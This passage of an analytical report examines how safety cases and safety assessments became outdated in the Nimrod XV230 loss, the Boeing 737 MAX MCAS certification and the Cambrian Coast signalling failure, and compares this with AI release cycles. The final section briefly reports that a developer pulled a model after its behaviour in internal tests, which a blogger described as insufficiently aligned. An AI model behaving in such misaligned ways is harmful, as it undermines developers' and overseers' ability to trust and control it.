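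Cost cuts and reorganisation also distracted the ministry's team. In 1998, a group of RAF reviewers warned that the Nimrod force was trying to fly as much as usual with fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Their concerns were dismissed as "crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting that September, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review. From 2000, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years while being repeatedly reorganised. The Review found that these pressures led Baber and a colleague to give the safety case too little attention, but it did not excuse them.

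The Review was not a statutory inquiry, and it used the ministry's offices and some ministry staff. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, the microbiologist Pennington nevertheless thought that the Review's conclusions and its readiness to name people left no doubt about its independence.

### Wrong on the day it was finished

The manual by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates British military flying, compares what the safety case contained with the real aircraft.

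| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment detected and put out fires in the affected zone | The zone had neither kind of equipment |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some of the insulation was in poor condition |
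| Fuel pipe leaks were improbable | Coupling leaks were common |

The first row shows a mismatch with the aircraft as built, like a drawing that specifies the wrong valve. The second is the clearest case of a stale claim. It roughly described the duct's original purpose but had been wrong since about 1979, so it was roughly 25 years out of date when the engineers wrote it down. The third includes deterioration that engineers hadn't recorded.

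The safety case was new, so poor upkeep does not explain these errors. Even if the RAF had then followed a perfect procedure for updating it after each modification, the errors would have stayed because no new change affected them. They might also have made the next decision worse. For example, an engineer might have accepted a modification that could spill more fuel because the safety case wrongly listed a fire suppression system in the bay.

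Updating the safety case after each of the three modifications might not have been enough either. Kelly and McDermid's procedure follows recorded links from a changed item to the claims that depend on it. But on the Nimrod, the important link between the fuel system and the duct was that they were close together. *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) calls this a zonal hazard, an unsafe interaction between systems that arises from their positions.

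Suppose the liquid in the tank example is flammable, and someone runs a steam pipe beneath the relief valve's outlet. The valve can still pass 100 litres a minute and the operators still have their ten minutes, so someone checking those claims would find nothing to revise. But the first time the valve opens, the liquid could catch fire. An engineer standing next to the tank is more likely to notice this than one reading the safety case.

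Comparing the safety case with a Nimrod would have exposed the missing fire equipment and the gaps in the insulation, and asking the crew would have corrected the claim about the duct. The overflow was harder to find because it meant combining two facts from earlier flights, that fuel could escape from a valve during refuelling and that fuel running back along the outside of the fuselage could re-enter through joints and seals. FlightGlobal reports that flight tests had also identified the risk of fuel venting onto a hot pipe. The people who wrote the safety case didn't use this knowledge.

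### Twelve faults and six principles

The Review also criticised military safety cases in general. The table summarises the 12 faults that Haddon-Cave listed.

| Fault | What he objected to |
|---|---|
| Length | Repetition and excessive detail, sometimes to justify the bill |
| Obscure language | Text that few people can understand |
| No sense of priority | Trivial hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones |
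| Archaeology | For old aircraft, authors dig through design papers from decades ago |
| Routine outsourcing | Consultants write about aircraft they may never have seen |
| Too little operator input | Crews and maintainers have little or no part in the work |
| Disproportionate cost | The price doesn't match the risk or the modification |
| Age ignored | Authors describe the aircraft as designed and overlook its deterioration |
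| Compliance only | Authors fill in a standard format to satisfy a rule |
| Weak audits | Auditors check the process and not the content |
| Self-fulfilling arguments | Authors set out to show safety and don't ask what could make the aircraft unsafe |
| Not living documents | The finished document sits on a shelf |

The full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. At RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, very few people knew it existed. Someone there who noticed a mistake would have had no practical way to correct it.

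The list doesn't show how common the faults were, because it gives neither the number of safety cases examined nor the share with each fault. It is one investigator's judgement, though Haddon-Cave noted that Lord Cullen had heard several similar complaints from witnesses in the railway industry.

He recommended that future safety cases be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" meant that the armed services and their regulator should write and maintain them, with front-line crews and maintainers taking a major part. "Document-lite" meant limiting the paperwork. Each aircraft type would have one concise safety case for its whole life and a single register of risks.

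Most of the six principles concern the form of the document, and a short, clear safety case could still contain the false claim about the fire extinguishers. But workers are more likely to read a short one, as in the offshore industry. The home-grown principle goes further by involving people who know how the aircraft works in service, such as a Nimrod flight engineer, who would have known that the duct was hot in flight.

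Haddon-Cave also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly on old aircraft. They said engineers should start with the aircraft's current use, identify its hazards, and focus on those with inadequate controls. They warned against trying to "reverse engineer" the safety case that someone should have written when the aircraft was new. Their approach would have suited the Nimrod, whose danger came from the combination of its original design, two later changes and the way it was being used.

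### The confirmation bias objection

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has raised a more basic objection to safety cases. She says that when engineers are asked to argue that a system is safe, confirmation bias will lead them to discount evidence that it isn't. She wants them to look instead for ways the system could cause harm.

Haddon-Cave's eleventh fault is much the same. He also warned about Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with a main claim at the top, usually that the system is safe, divided into smaller claims below. He said engineers must make sure that "logic drives the answer" instead of working towards a conclusion chosen in advance.

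He still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" for analysing and reducing risk if people use them properly. To counter the bias, he proposed that authors write a "risk case", in which they would argue that they had controlled the risks and would have to point out where the controls fell short.

In a 2008 article that the MAA summarises, Kelly argued that safety cases work only if someone with the right skills challenges their claims and assumptions. Such a challenge will expose weak arguments. The ministry's ASEMS guidance follows the same idea, imposing a duty to try to refute the safety case throughout a system's life.

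The Nimrod case gives each side some support. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe and graded its hazards accordingly, as Leveson would predict. Kelly's safeguard was formally in place, since QinetiQ was the independent adviser. But QinetiQ approved reports it hadn't read, which shows how easily this safeguard can fail.

But the engineers did look for hazards, and they found the danger from the duct. The worst mistakes came afterwards, when BAE Systems left H73 unresolved and the ministry's team rated it tolerable. People who are convinced that an aircraft is safe could make the same mistakes in a hazard analysis without a safety case. Leveson's objection is therefore a good reason to have someone argue that a system is unsafe, but the Nimrod is weaker evidence for abandoning safety cases. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar systems assessed with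 and without safety cases.

### What the ministry changed

In December 2009, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government would respond to the Nimrod review (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The ministry didn't adopt the name "risk case", and the armed forces still write "air system safety cases". The old name is one that other industries use, but it keeps the emphasis on showing safety that Haddon-Cave had wanted to remove.

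The main reform was the MAA, which started work on 1 April 2010 as an independent regulator with authority over all three services. Senior commanders became "duty holders", personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. This addressed one of the problems in the Nimrod project, where a junior team member had managed the safety case without proper supervision.

In September 2010, ministry staff were validating the safety case for the Nimrod MRA4, the planned replacement for XV230's type. They reportedly found an uninsulated section of hot air pipe in an area that also contained fuel pipes. The check identified the defect before the aircraft entered service, but the manufacturer had still missed a hazard like the one in XV230 nearly a year after the Review described it.

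An external audit panel examined the new regulator's progress in 2012 and marked 10 of the 20 recommendations on setting up the MAA as completed. MEAP's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* also records that the MAA had never been fully staffed. The team that ran its database of accidents, incidents and hazards had been too busy with other work to make full use of the information. This matters for keeping safety cases current, because an engineer could learn from such a database that coupling leaks are far more common than a safety case assumes.

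The MAA's audits found that people didn't properly understand how to develop and use a strong safety case, especially while the ministry was buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. Too often, safety cases were collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claims. When an aircraft changes, engineers can't tell from such a collection which claims the change affects.

To address this, the MAA commissioned research that reported in October 2016, ten years after the loss of XV230, and adopted the recommendations it thought appropriate. In its manual, the MAA now asks for an argument that covers the whole life of the aircraft and includes training, people and logistics as well as equipment. The argument must match the aircraft as designed, maintained and operated, because the Nimrod safety case was wrong in all three respects.

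The manual doesn't give the number of safety cases the MAA audited or the share that were out of date, so it shows that the problem continued after the Review, but not how common it was or whether it has become less common. It does say that when the work is left until an aircraft is in service, the measures needed to manage its risks often restrict how the forces can use it.

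## Civil aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

The Nimrod's safety case was wrong about decades-old modifications, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX's safety assessment was out of date before the aircraft entered service. During flight tests, Boeing extended a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to low speeds but didn't revise the safety assessment to match. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS, killing all 346 people on board.

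### Assessing what has changed

The manufacturer of a civil airliner has to show the FAA that its design meets detailed regulations, but there is no single document called a safety case. For critical systems, the manufacturer mostly uses system safety assessments. Engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate the effect of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. They then show that the more harmful failures are suitably unlikely. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and what warnings, procedures and training the crew need.

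The MAX was a derivative, a new version of an approved aircraft. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the fourth generation. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must assess only the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined how the FAA's Changed Product Rule, which covers the certification of modified aircraft designs, was applied to the MAX. The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked well for assessing separate changes but poorly for assessing how changes interact with the rest of an aircraft.

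The tank example shows the gap. Suppose the owner fits a pump that starts automatically whenever an old level gauge reads low. The gauge hasn't changed and the pump doesn't affect how it works, so nobody has to reassess it. But a gauge stuck at "low", which used to be a nuisance, would now make the pump overfill the tank.

The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing kept them unchanged from the previous model, the 737 NG. MCAS depended on these sensors but didn't affect them. The review team recommended that manufacturers also assess the "areas affecting a change".

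### From fast turns to low speeds

If the angle of attack becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that in tight turns at high speed, when this angle was already high, the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing designed MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

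In March 2016, Boeing decided to use MCAS at low speeds too, because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable without it. The change also gave MCAS more power to push the nose down in some conditions, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds" (2020).

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It pushed the nose down if one sensor gave a high reading, without comparing that reading with the other sensor's. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

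The review team compared versions of the MCAS software requirements with Boeing's safety analysis.

| Version | Speeds covered | Documented safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High | Yes |
| Revision D | High and low | None found |
| Revision E, the certified version | High and low | None found |

Boeing did reconsider the hazard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that after the March 2016 change, pilots re-evaluated the MCAS hazards in a motion simulator and Boeing left the ratings unchanged. This is compatible with the review team's finding, because a company can recheck a rating without updating the assessment. But anyone who read the assessment later would have found an analysis of the earlier, high-speed function.

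### Four seconds to respond

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of the four ratings. It assumed pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, counter it with the controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued.

The time allowed for a pilot to respond came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often assumes one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. The assumption was that a pilot could easily overcome that movement.

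The first activation lasted 10 seconds in the first crash, Lion Air flight 610, and 9 seconds in the second, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would have moved about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees, more than twice as far as the assumption allowed. A separate test of how the MAX handled with its stabiliser out of position used a displacement of only 0.6 degrees, based on three seconds at a slower rate.

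Boeing also concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. That conclusion holds only if they correct it fully. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the crew move it back 2. After six activations it is 3 degrees out of position, even though the crew responded every time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots didn't fully counter the last few.

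The review team found no studies to support the FAA's response times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews constantly watched what the autopilot was doing. Crews are now less likely to do so because automation is more reliable, and a test pilot who knows which fault is coming is a poor model for an airline pilot who expects none. The guidance had therefore become outdated, as a safety case can, and Boeing's assessment had the same problem because it relied on that guidance.

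### What the simulator left out

To test its assumptions, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, because it wanted to test the pilots' response whatever the cause.

On the accident flights, the same false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect a pilot's response.

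Boeing reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews handle a false angle-of-attack reading. The review team found that MCAS invalidated these assumptions under certain conditions, because a false reading could now make MCAS push the nose down as well as set off warnings. Kelly and McDermid's procedure for tracing a change might have revealed this if the links it relies on had existed. But Boeing recorded its assumptions on internal "coordination sheets", separately from the system requirements, and the review team saw no obvious process for checking that they remained valid.

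Boeing missed the problem in another analysis because it had examined only the worst case. For the angle-of-attack sensors, this was the loss of one sensor while the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, the highest rating, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a false reading from a single sensor much more dangerous. If, for example, each of the two sensors gave a false reading once in 100,000 flights and the worst case occurred once in a billion, a false reading from a single sensor would be 20,000 times as common as the combination Boeing analysed.

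### What reached the FAA

The FAA delegates much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, overseen by an FAA office of 45 people, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially retained the review of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated that too.

Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system with limited range and use, so it was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, according to The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*. The article describes a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA. Fox Business' *Boeing kept FAA in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes* quotes the same report's finding that Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents about the increase in MCAS's power. FAA flight-test staff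 knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they didn't.

The training staff also lacked information because the description of MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs didn't fully understand the function.

The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, and received it too late to influence the design. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the safety assessment Boeing submitted did not include key assumptions about pilot reactions. Even a careful reviewer would have struggled to challenge those assumptions. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash (ARY News' *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes*).

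### Boeing's account

Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already used a version of it. They thought high-speed flight was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds didn't seem to require a new assessment. Boeing also told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and the NTSB confirmed that the assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

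This is a good defence against the charge that Boeing invented a convenient standard for the MAX, but a weaker defence of the decision not to revise the assessment. The tanker's version covered only high speeds, so its record was limited evidence about the low-speed function. The review team also thought the MAX version differed enough from the tanker's that Boeing should have highlighted it to the FAA as a novelty.

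According to *Safety board*, an Associated Press report by Koenig and Krisher, Boeing has also said that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. An earlier flight partly supports this, because its crew recovered, though not in the way the assessment assumed. They flew the same aircraft with the same false reading the day before the Lion Air crash. After several activations, they turned off the electric stabiliser controls. The captain turned the controls back on once, but the problem returned almost immediately, and the crew completed the flight with the controls off, using the manual wheel.

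The Ethiopian crew also appear to have turned off the electric controls, but the stabiliser was still out of position when they did. Knowing the procedure was not always enough, because the manual wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and displacement increase. The review team therefore wanted the procedure to put more emphasis on correcting the stabiliser electrically first. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a statement that the investigators had found a gap between the assumptions and what the crews experienced, but that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

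### One function on one aircraft

Few safety assessments have received this much scrutiny. The investigators traced one assumption from FAA guidance to a hazard rating, and from there to a design that relied on one sensor. They knew where to look because of two crashes. For the same reason, the case can't show how often manufacturers leave an assessment out of date. The review team examined one aircraft's flight controls and had no comparison group of derivatives that had flown safely.

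Accident rates can't show how many safety assessments are out of date, because an outdated assessment may do no harm for years if the sensor it omits never fails. The review team's chairman put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, but many assessments could be out of date without changing that figure.

The NTSB suspected that the problem went beyond the MAX, since the FAA allowed other manufacturers to make similar assumptions. It recommended that the FAA require a check of the safety assessments for all other US-certified airliners where the manufacturer had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Counting the assessments that failed this check could provide a failure rate. A simpler check would be to compare the software version in each assessment with the version the FAA certified. On the MAX, this would have shown that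 the assessment used Revision C but the FAA certified Revision E.

### Reforms since 2020

The FAA handled the redesigned MAX differently. Boeing supplied an integrated safety assessment, dated 25 August 2020, for the new version of MCAS, and an independent panel accepted it (FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022)). According to HSToday, the FAA also decided for itself whether the design changes met the regulations, instead of delegating this to Boeing. The FAA completed the recertification on 18 November 2020.

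The FAA's retesting of pilots' reaction times to an MCAS failure is less reassuring. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the simulator tests. If they were right, the company had interfered with a check on the assumption that had failed.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. In August 2024, the FAA updated its rules on system safety assessments. A working group had proposed changes in 2001, and the MAX review team had complained that the delay let manufacturers keep using "geriatric guidance".

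The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. Two were still open in June 2026. They called for the FAA to set clearer procedures for its group that evaluates manufacturers' assumptions about how crews will respond, and to update the Changed Product Rule. The closure of the other 12 is evidence that the FAA took the steps it had agreed to, but not that those steps would catch another outdated assessment.

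The open recommendation on the Changed Product Rule concerns the gap that left the angle-of-attack sensors out of the assessment. For the redesigned MAX, the FAA required Boeing to show how its changes affected the safe operation of the aircraft and the whole speed trim system, which includes MCAS. Until the FAA updates the rule, getting the same analysis for the next derivative may depend on FAA staff knowing enough to ask for it.

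## Rail: a signalling software failure and the end of operators' safety cases

Engineers approved signalling software for the Cambrian Coast line in Wales partly by comparing it with a version for a French railway, and the French system later changed. In October 2017, a train on the line approached a level crossing at 80 km/h (50 mph) instead of the permitted 30 km/h (19 mph) because the signalling system had lost the speed restriction.

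Signalling suppliers still write safety cases for their equipment. British train operators had to hold safety cases too, under regulations of 1994 and 2000, until the government replaced the operators' safety cases with certified management systems in 2006.

### A restart that lost the speed limits

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the failure in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The line has no trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, which the driver sees on a screen. Signallers enter temporary speed limits through a separate system, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In 2017 the line had seven of these limits, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see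 a train coming.

The radio block centre restarted itself after certain conflicts or exceptional events, about 10 to 12 times a year. Permanent speed limits survived a restart, but temporary ones were stored in memory that a restart cleared, so GEST had to send them again.

Shortly after 11 pm on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted and GEST failed to send it the speed limits, probably because GEST's database had become corrupted. GEST's screen still showed all seven limits as active. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list, as their procedure required, and the two matched, so trains could run again. Three drivers passed over the line the next morning without reporting a problem. The fourth reported one after his train had gone through a 30 km/h limit at 80 km/h, though nobody was hurt.

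The temporary speed limits had been in place for between one and three years, although industry standards normally allow six months. Network Rail, which owns the track and signalling, was planning to close or upgrade the crossings instead of lowering the permanent limits. If it had made the temporary limits permanent, they would have stayed in force after the restart.

### One program on both sides of the check

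European rules required the system to enforce speed limits at safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels, which corresponds to about one dangerous random failure in a billion hours. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), had designed GEST only to level 2 and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

The check could do this only if the screen got its information independently of the process that sent the limits. In GEST, one part of the program both sent the limits and supplied the screen. When it failed, the limits didn't reach the radio block centre and the screen kept showing the data from before the restart.

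This was a common-cause failure, like a program fault that stops every channel of a reactor protection system. As an invented example, suppose the upload and the screen each fail once in 1,000 restarts, and there are 11 restarts a year. Both would fail together about once in 91,000 years if their faults were independent, but about once in 91 years if they shared a single fault, and signallers could not detect that failure by checking the screen.

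The system failed about six and a half years after it fully entered service. If it had met the target of no more than one failure per billion hours (roughly 114,000 years), it would have had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failing so soon. One failure can't establish a rate, but RAIB also concluded from the design that the system didn't achieve the intended level.

The safety documents included a requirement that the data on the screen always match the data in the radio block centre, and they linked it to a validation test. But the test could not show whether the requirement was met.

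The specifications also didn't require separate data paths for the screen and the upload. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software specification, and colleagues in Spain developed the software. RAIB thought the team in Spain probably didn't know that the paths had to be separate.

### A safety argument borrowed from France

GEST began as software for the high-speed line between Madrid and Lerida. Ansaldo adapted it for the Cambrian lines and for a French high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg. Ansaldo then based much of the Cambrian safety argument on the French project. The GEST safety report stated that the French product "meets safety requirements" and argued that the modifications for the Cambrian lines preserved its integrity level.

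The report didn't mention that the French design was unfinished. After the Cambrian approval, Ansaldo changed the French radio block centre so that temporary speed limits survived a restart. It made the change because track maintenance staff in France enter the limits from a different location and would otherwise have had to verify them after every restart. The change also happened to remove from the French system a danger that remained in Wales.

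Ansaldo could have made the same change on the Cambrian lines even after they opened, but considered it unnecessary because signallers checked the screen. That check wasn't independent, so the Cambrian safety argument was wrong from the start. The argument then went further out of date even though the Cambrian system hadn't changed. Reviewing it only when that system was modified would not have revealed either problem.

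An independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had asked for evidence of a full independent assessment of the French version, and gave this query its most serious grade. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because the French railway company, SNCF, hadn't required one. It supplied SNCF's review of a document covering the whole French signalling system, and Lloyd's Register Rail closed the query. Unlike QinetiQ, which had approved reports on the Nimrod without reading them, Lloyd's Register Rail read the documents and asked a good question, but it accepted an answer that didn't settle it.

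Network Rail countersigned the safety report. RAIB thought that Network Rail should have recognised the gaps, but that it probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements rigorously because the Cambrian project was an early British use of the technology.

### The missing records

Investigators could find only limited information from the original design work. Hitachi had to work out how GEST operated from the software itself and build a replica, in France, of the control centre's system. The company could produce no documented analysis of whether a single software failure could make the screen show incorrect information. An engineer who wanted to modify GEST before the incident would have had the same difficulty working out what a change would affect.

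More evidence was lost while staff were restoring the service. A technician deleted the GEST database on the advice of Ansaldo's support engineer, and the system overwrote its event log. Neither company had issued guidance on what to save, and the two men had not found these records useful before. Without this evidence, RAIB could identify the corrupted database only as the probable cause.

After the failure, staff initially had to enter every temporary speed limit by hand and send out a test train after a restart. Network Rail later replaced this with a second restart and an independent check against a data logger, plus a daily check that trains were receiving the limits. These checks compensated for the flaw in the safety argument but added work while it remained.

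RAIB made five recommendations to Network Rail and Hitachi. More than six years after the incident, a letter from Stewart (2024), of the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, announced that the last two were closed. For the recommendation on how Network Rail oversees new and modified software, RAIB records that the ORR relied on Network Rail's own report that it had completed the work.

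### Approving changed software under EN 50129

EN 50129, the European standard for approving electronic signalling systems, divides the safety argument into three kinds of safety case:

| Safety case | What it covers | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A product that many systems can use | A model of relief valve |
| Generic application | A set of products for one type of use | A standard design with a pump, valve and alarm |
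| Specific application | The design and construction of one installation | The tank at one site |

According to the guidance that accompanied the related standard EN 50126, a product safety case should state how the product connects with other products and the conditions under which it meets its safety target. These statements can limit the rework when a supplier changes the software, as in the UK avionics companies' modular safety cases, because other safety cases need reviewing only if a condition they rely on no longer holds.

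The Cambrian project shows one way for a supplier to get modified software approved:

1. The supplier chooses an existing version as the baseline and identifies what will differ.
2. Its engineers analyse whether the differences create hazards, and record the safety requirements that follow.
3. They test the new version against the requirements and write a report arguing that it keeps the required integrity level.
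4. An independent assessor reviews the safety case, and the client's review panel decides whether to accept it.

Basing each version's safety argument on a baseline avoids repeating the whole argument, but any error in the baseline carries over. The supplier and the client also need to know when the baseline changes, since a correction to one version may reveal a fault in another. The GEST baseline was still under development and had no safety case of its own. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case, or an equivalent, would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi said such a safety case would have been impossible because GEST ran on a commercially available platform.

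The EN standards remain in use. The Irish rail regulator's guidance, O'Sullivan's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, treats them and a European method for assessing the risks of changes as current best practice. It also asks applicants to set out the assumptions and dependencies in each chapter of a project's safety case. The ORR's guidance on the European method, *CSM REA*, includes an annex on deciding whether a change is significant. Engineers offshore and at US nuclear plants make similar judgements.

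### Why operators stopped writing safety cases

Train operators' safety cases covered how a company ran its trains. The first rules, the *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, took effect in February 1994, and *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* followed in December 2000. Since the end of September 2006, *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* have instead required a company to have a safety management system and a current safety certificate to run trains on the main line.

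The government gave its reasons in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006), which includes an impact assessment. A European directive required the new system, so Britain could not keep the old one unchanged.

| | Safety case | Safety certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Once, with no provision for withdrawal | For up to five years, and the regulator can revoke it |
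| Scheduled renewal | Review after three years | New submission every five years |
| Changes | The regulator had to agree to "material revisions" first | The operator notifies the regulator, with no formal agreement |
| External audit | Every year | No annual requirement |

The government also wanted a system that was "more streamlined, better targeted, less bureaucratic", and hoped to move inspectors from assessing documents to checking how operators controlled risks "on the ground". It expected this to improve safety but couldn't estimate how many accidents it would prevent. According to the impact assessment, the accident record had generally kept improving since privatisation in 1994, while operators held safety cases, so a worsening record was not the reason for the reform.

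### What a revision cost

The impact assessment is a rare source of figures for the cost of keeping a safety case current. Many of them come from HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations*. The assessment doesn't state the cost of a material revision directly, but it gives the cost of notifying the regulator of a small change under the new system, which it puts at a tenth of the cost of a revision. The last row of the table uses that ratio. All figures are in 2003 prices.

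| | Train or freight operator | Large contractor | Network Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safety case | £70,000–£120,000 | £40,000–£100,000 | £1.05 million |
| Three-year review | £11,000–£35,000 | £9,000–£40,000 | £103,000 |
| Material revision | £1,500–£15,000 | £4,000–£15,000 | £10,000–£70,000 |

The assessment assumed that each company revised its safety case every other year, rather than counting actual revisions. That would be 26 revisions a year for Network Rail and the 51 operators and large contractors on the main line. On that assumption, reviews and revisions together cost a train operator between about £4,400 and £19,200 a year, excluding the annual audit. This is much less than the cost of writing a new safety case. The figures don't suggest that revisions were the main expense, since at the upper estimates the scheduled reviews cost more per year.

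The new system wasn't clearly cheaper for operators either. The Department for Transport estimated that, over ten years, a typical train operator could save up to £81,000 or pay up to £50,000 more. For the main line as a whole, it estimated savings of between £470,000 and £6.8 million, but £3.6 million of that came from charter trains that would no longer need exemptions. Without the savings for charter trains and for small contractors that no longer needed safety cases, the result ranges from a saving of about £2.4 million to an extra cost of about £3.3 million.

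The saving from each change is also uncertain. Notifying the regulator of a small change would cost a tenth as much as a material revision, but the department assumed that a substantial change would cost as much under certificates as a material revision had under safety cases. The operator still had to assess the change.

### The case for keeping them

Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. He had heard complaints about railway safety cases much like those that Haddon-Cave later made about military ones. Yet according to Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions, his inquiry recommended moving the job of assessing and approving train operators' safety cases from Railtrack, which owned the track, to the Railways Inspectorate, a public regulator. This recommendation assumed that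 operators would go on writing safety cases.

The 2006 regulations put into effect other recommendations from the inquiry, about staff who do safety-critical work. They kept a public regulator in charge of accepting each operator's arrangements but ended its duty to agree to material revisions in advance. If an operator misjudges a change, an outsider is therefore less likely to correct the mistake before the change is made. Outside review can also miss errors, as it did with the flaw in the Cambrian project.

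Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, objected to losing another part of the old system, the requirement that train operators comply with Network Rail's safety case. In the tank example, such a requirement would let the valve's owner make the pump's owner stay within the valve's limit. The government replied that the directive treated companies as equal partners with a duty to cooperate. That avoids giving one company power over the others, but cooperation works only if each company knows which of its changes affect the others.

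Early evidence on the new system is limited. In BOMEL's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2008), a study for the regulator, 13 of 26 respondents said the regulations had already changed how their organisations managed safety. One reason respondents gave was a need for better company standards rather than a focus on the safety case's contents. Eighteen agreed that safety standards had been maintained so far. The survey was small and came soon after the reform, so it couldn't show whether operators now kept their safety arguments closer to how they ran their trains.

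## What carries over to AI developers who release updates often

The reasons safety arguments become outdated in other industries apply fairly well to companies that develop large AI models, but the timetables for revising those arguments don't. The signalling software on the Cambrian lines stayed the same for years, so a reviewer would have had plenty of time to compare it with its safety argument. An AI company can release a new model before a reviewer has finished assessing the last one.

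### How often the models change

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. Less than a month later, it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model had behaved in internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision but complained that the release cycle had become too fast. On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra, OpenAI introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears on its *Safety* news page. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and, after several other models, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported.

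A developer that released a model every six weeks would release about 43 models in the five years allowed between thorough reviews of an offshore safety case, and about 87 in the roughly ten years between periodic reviews at a British nuclear site.

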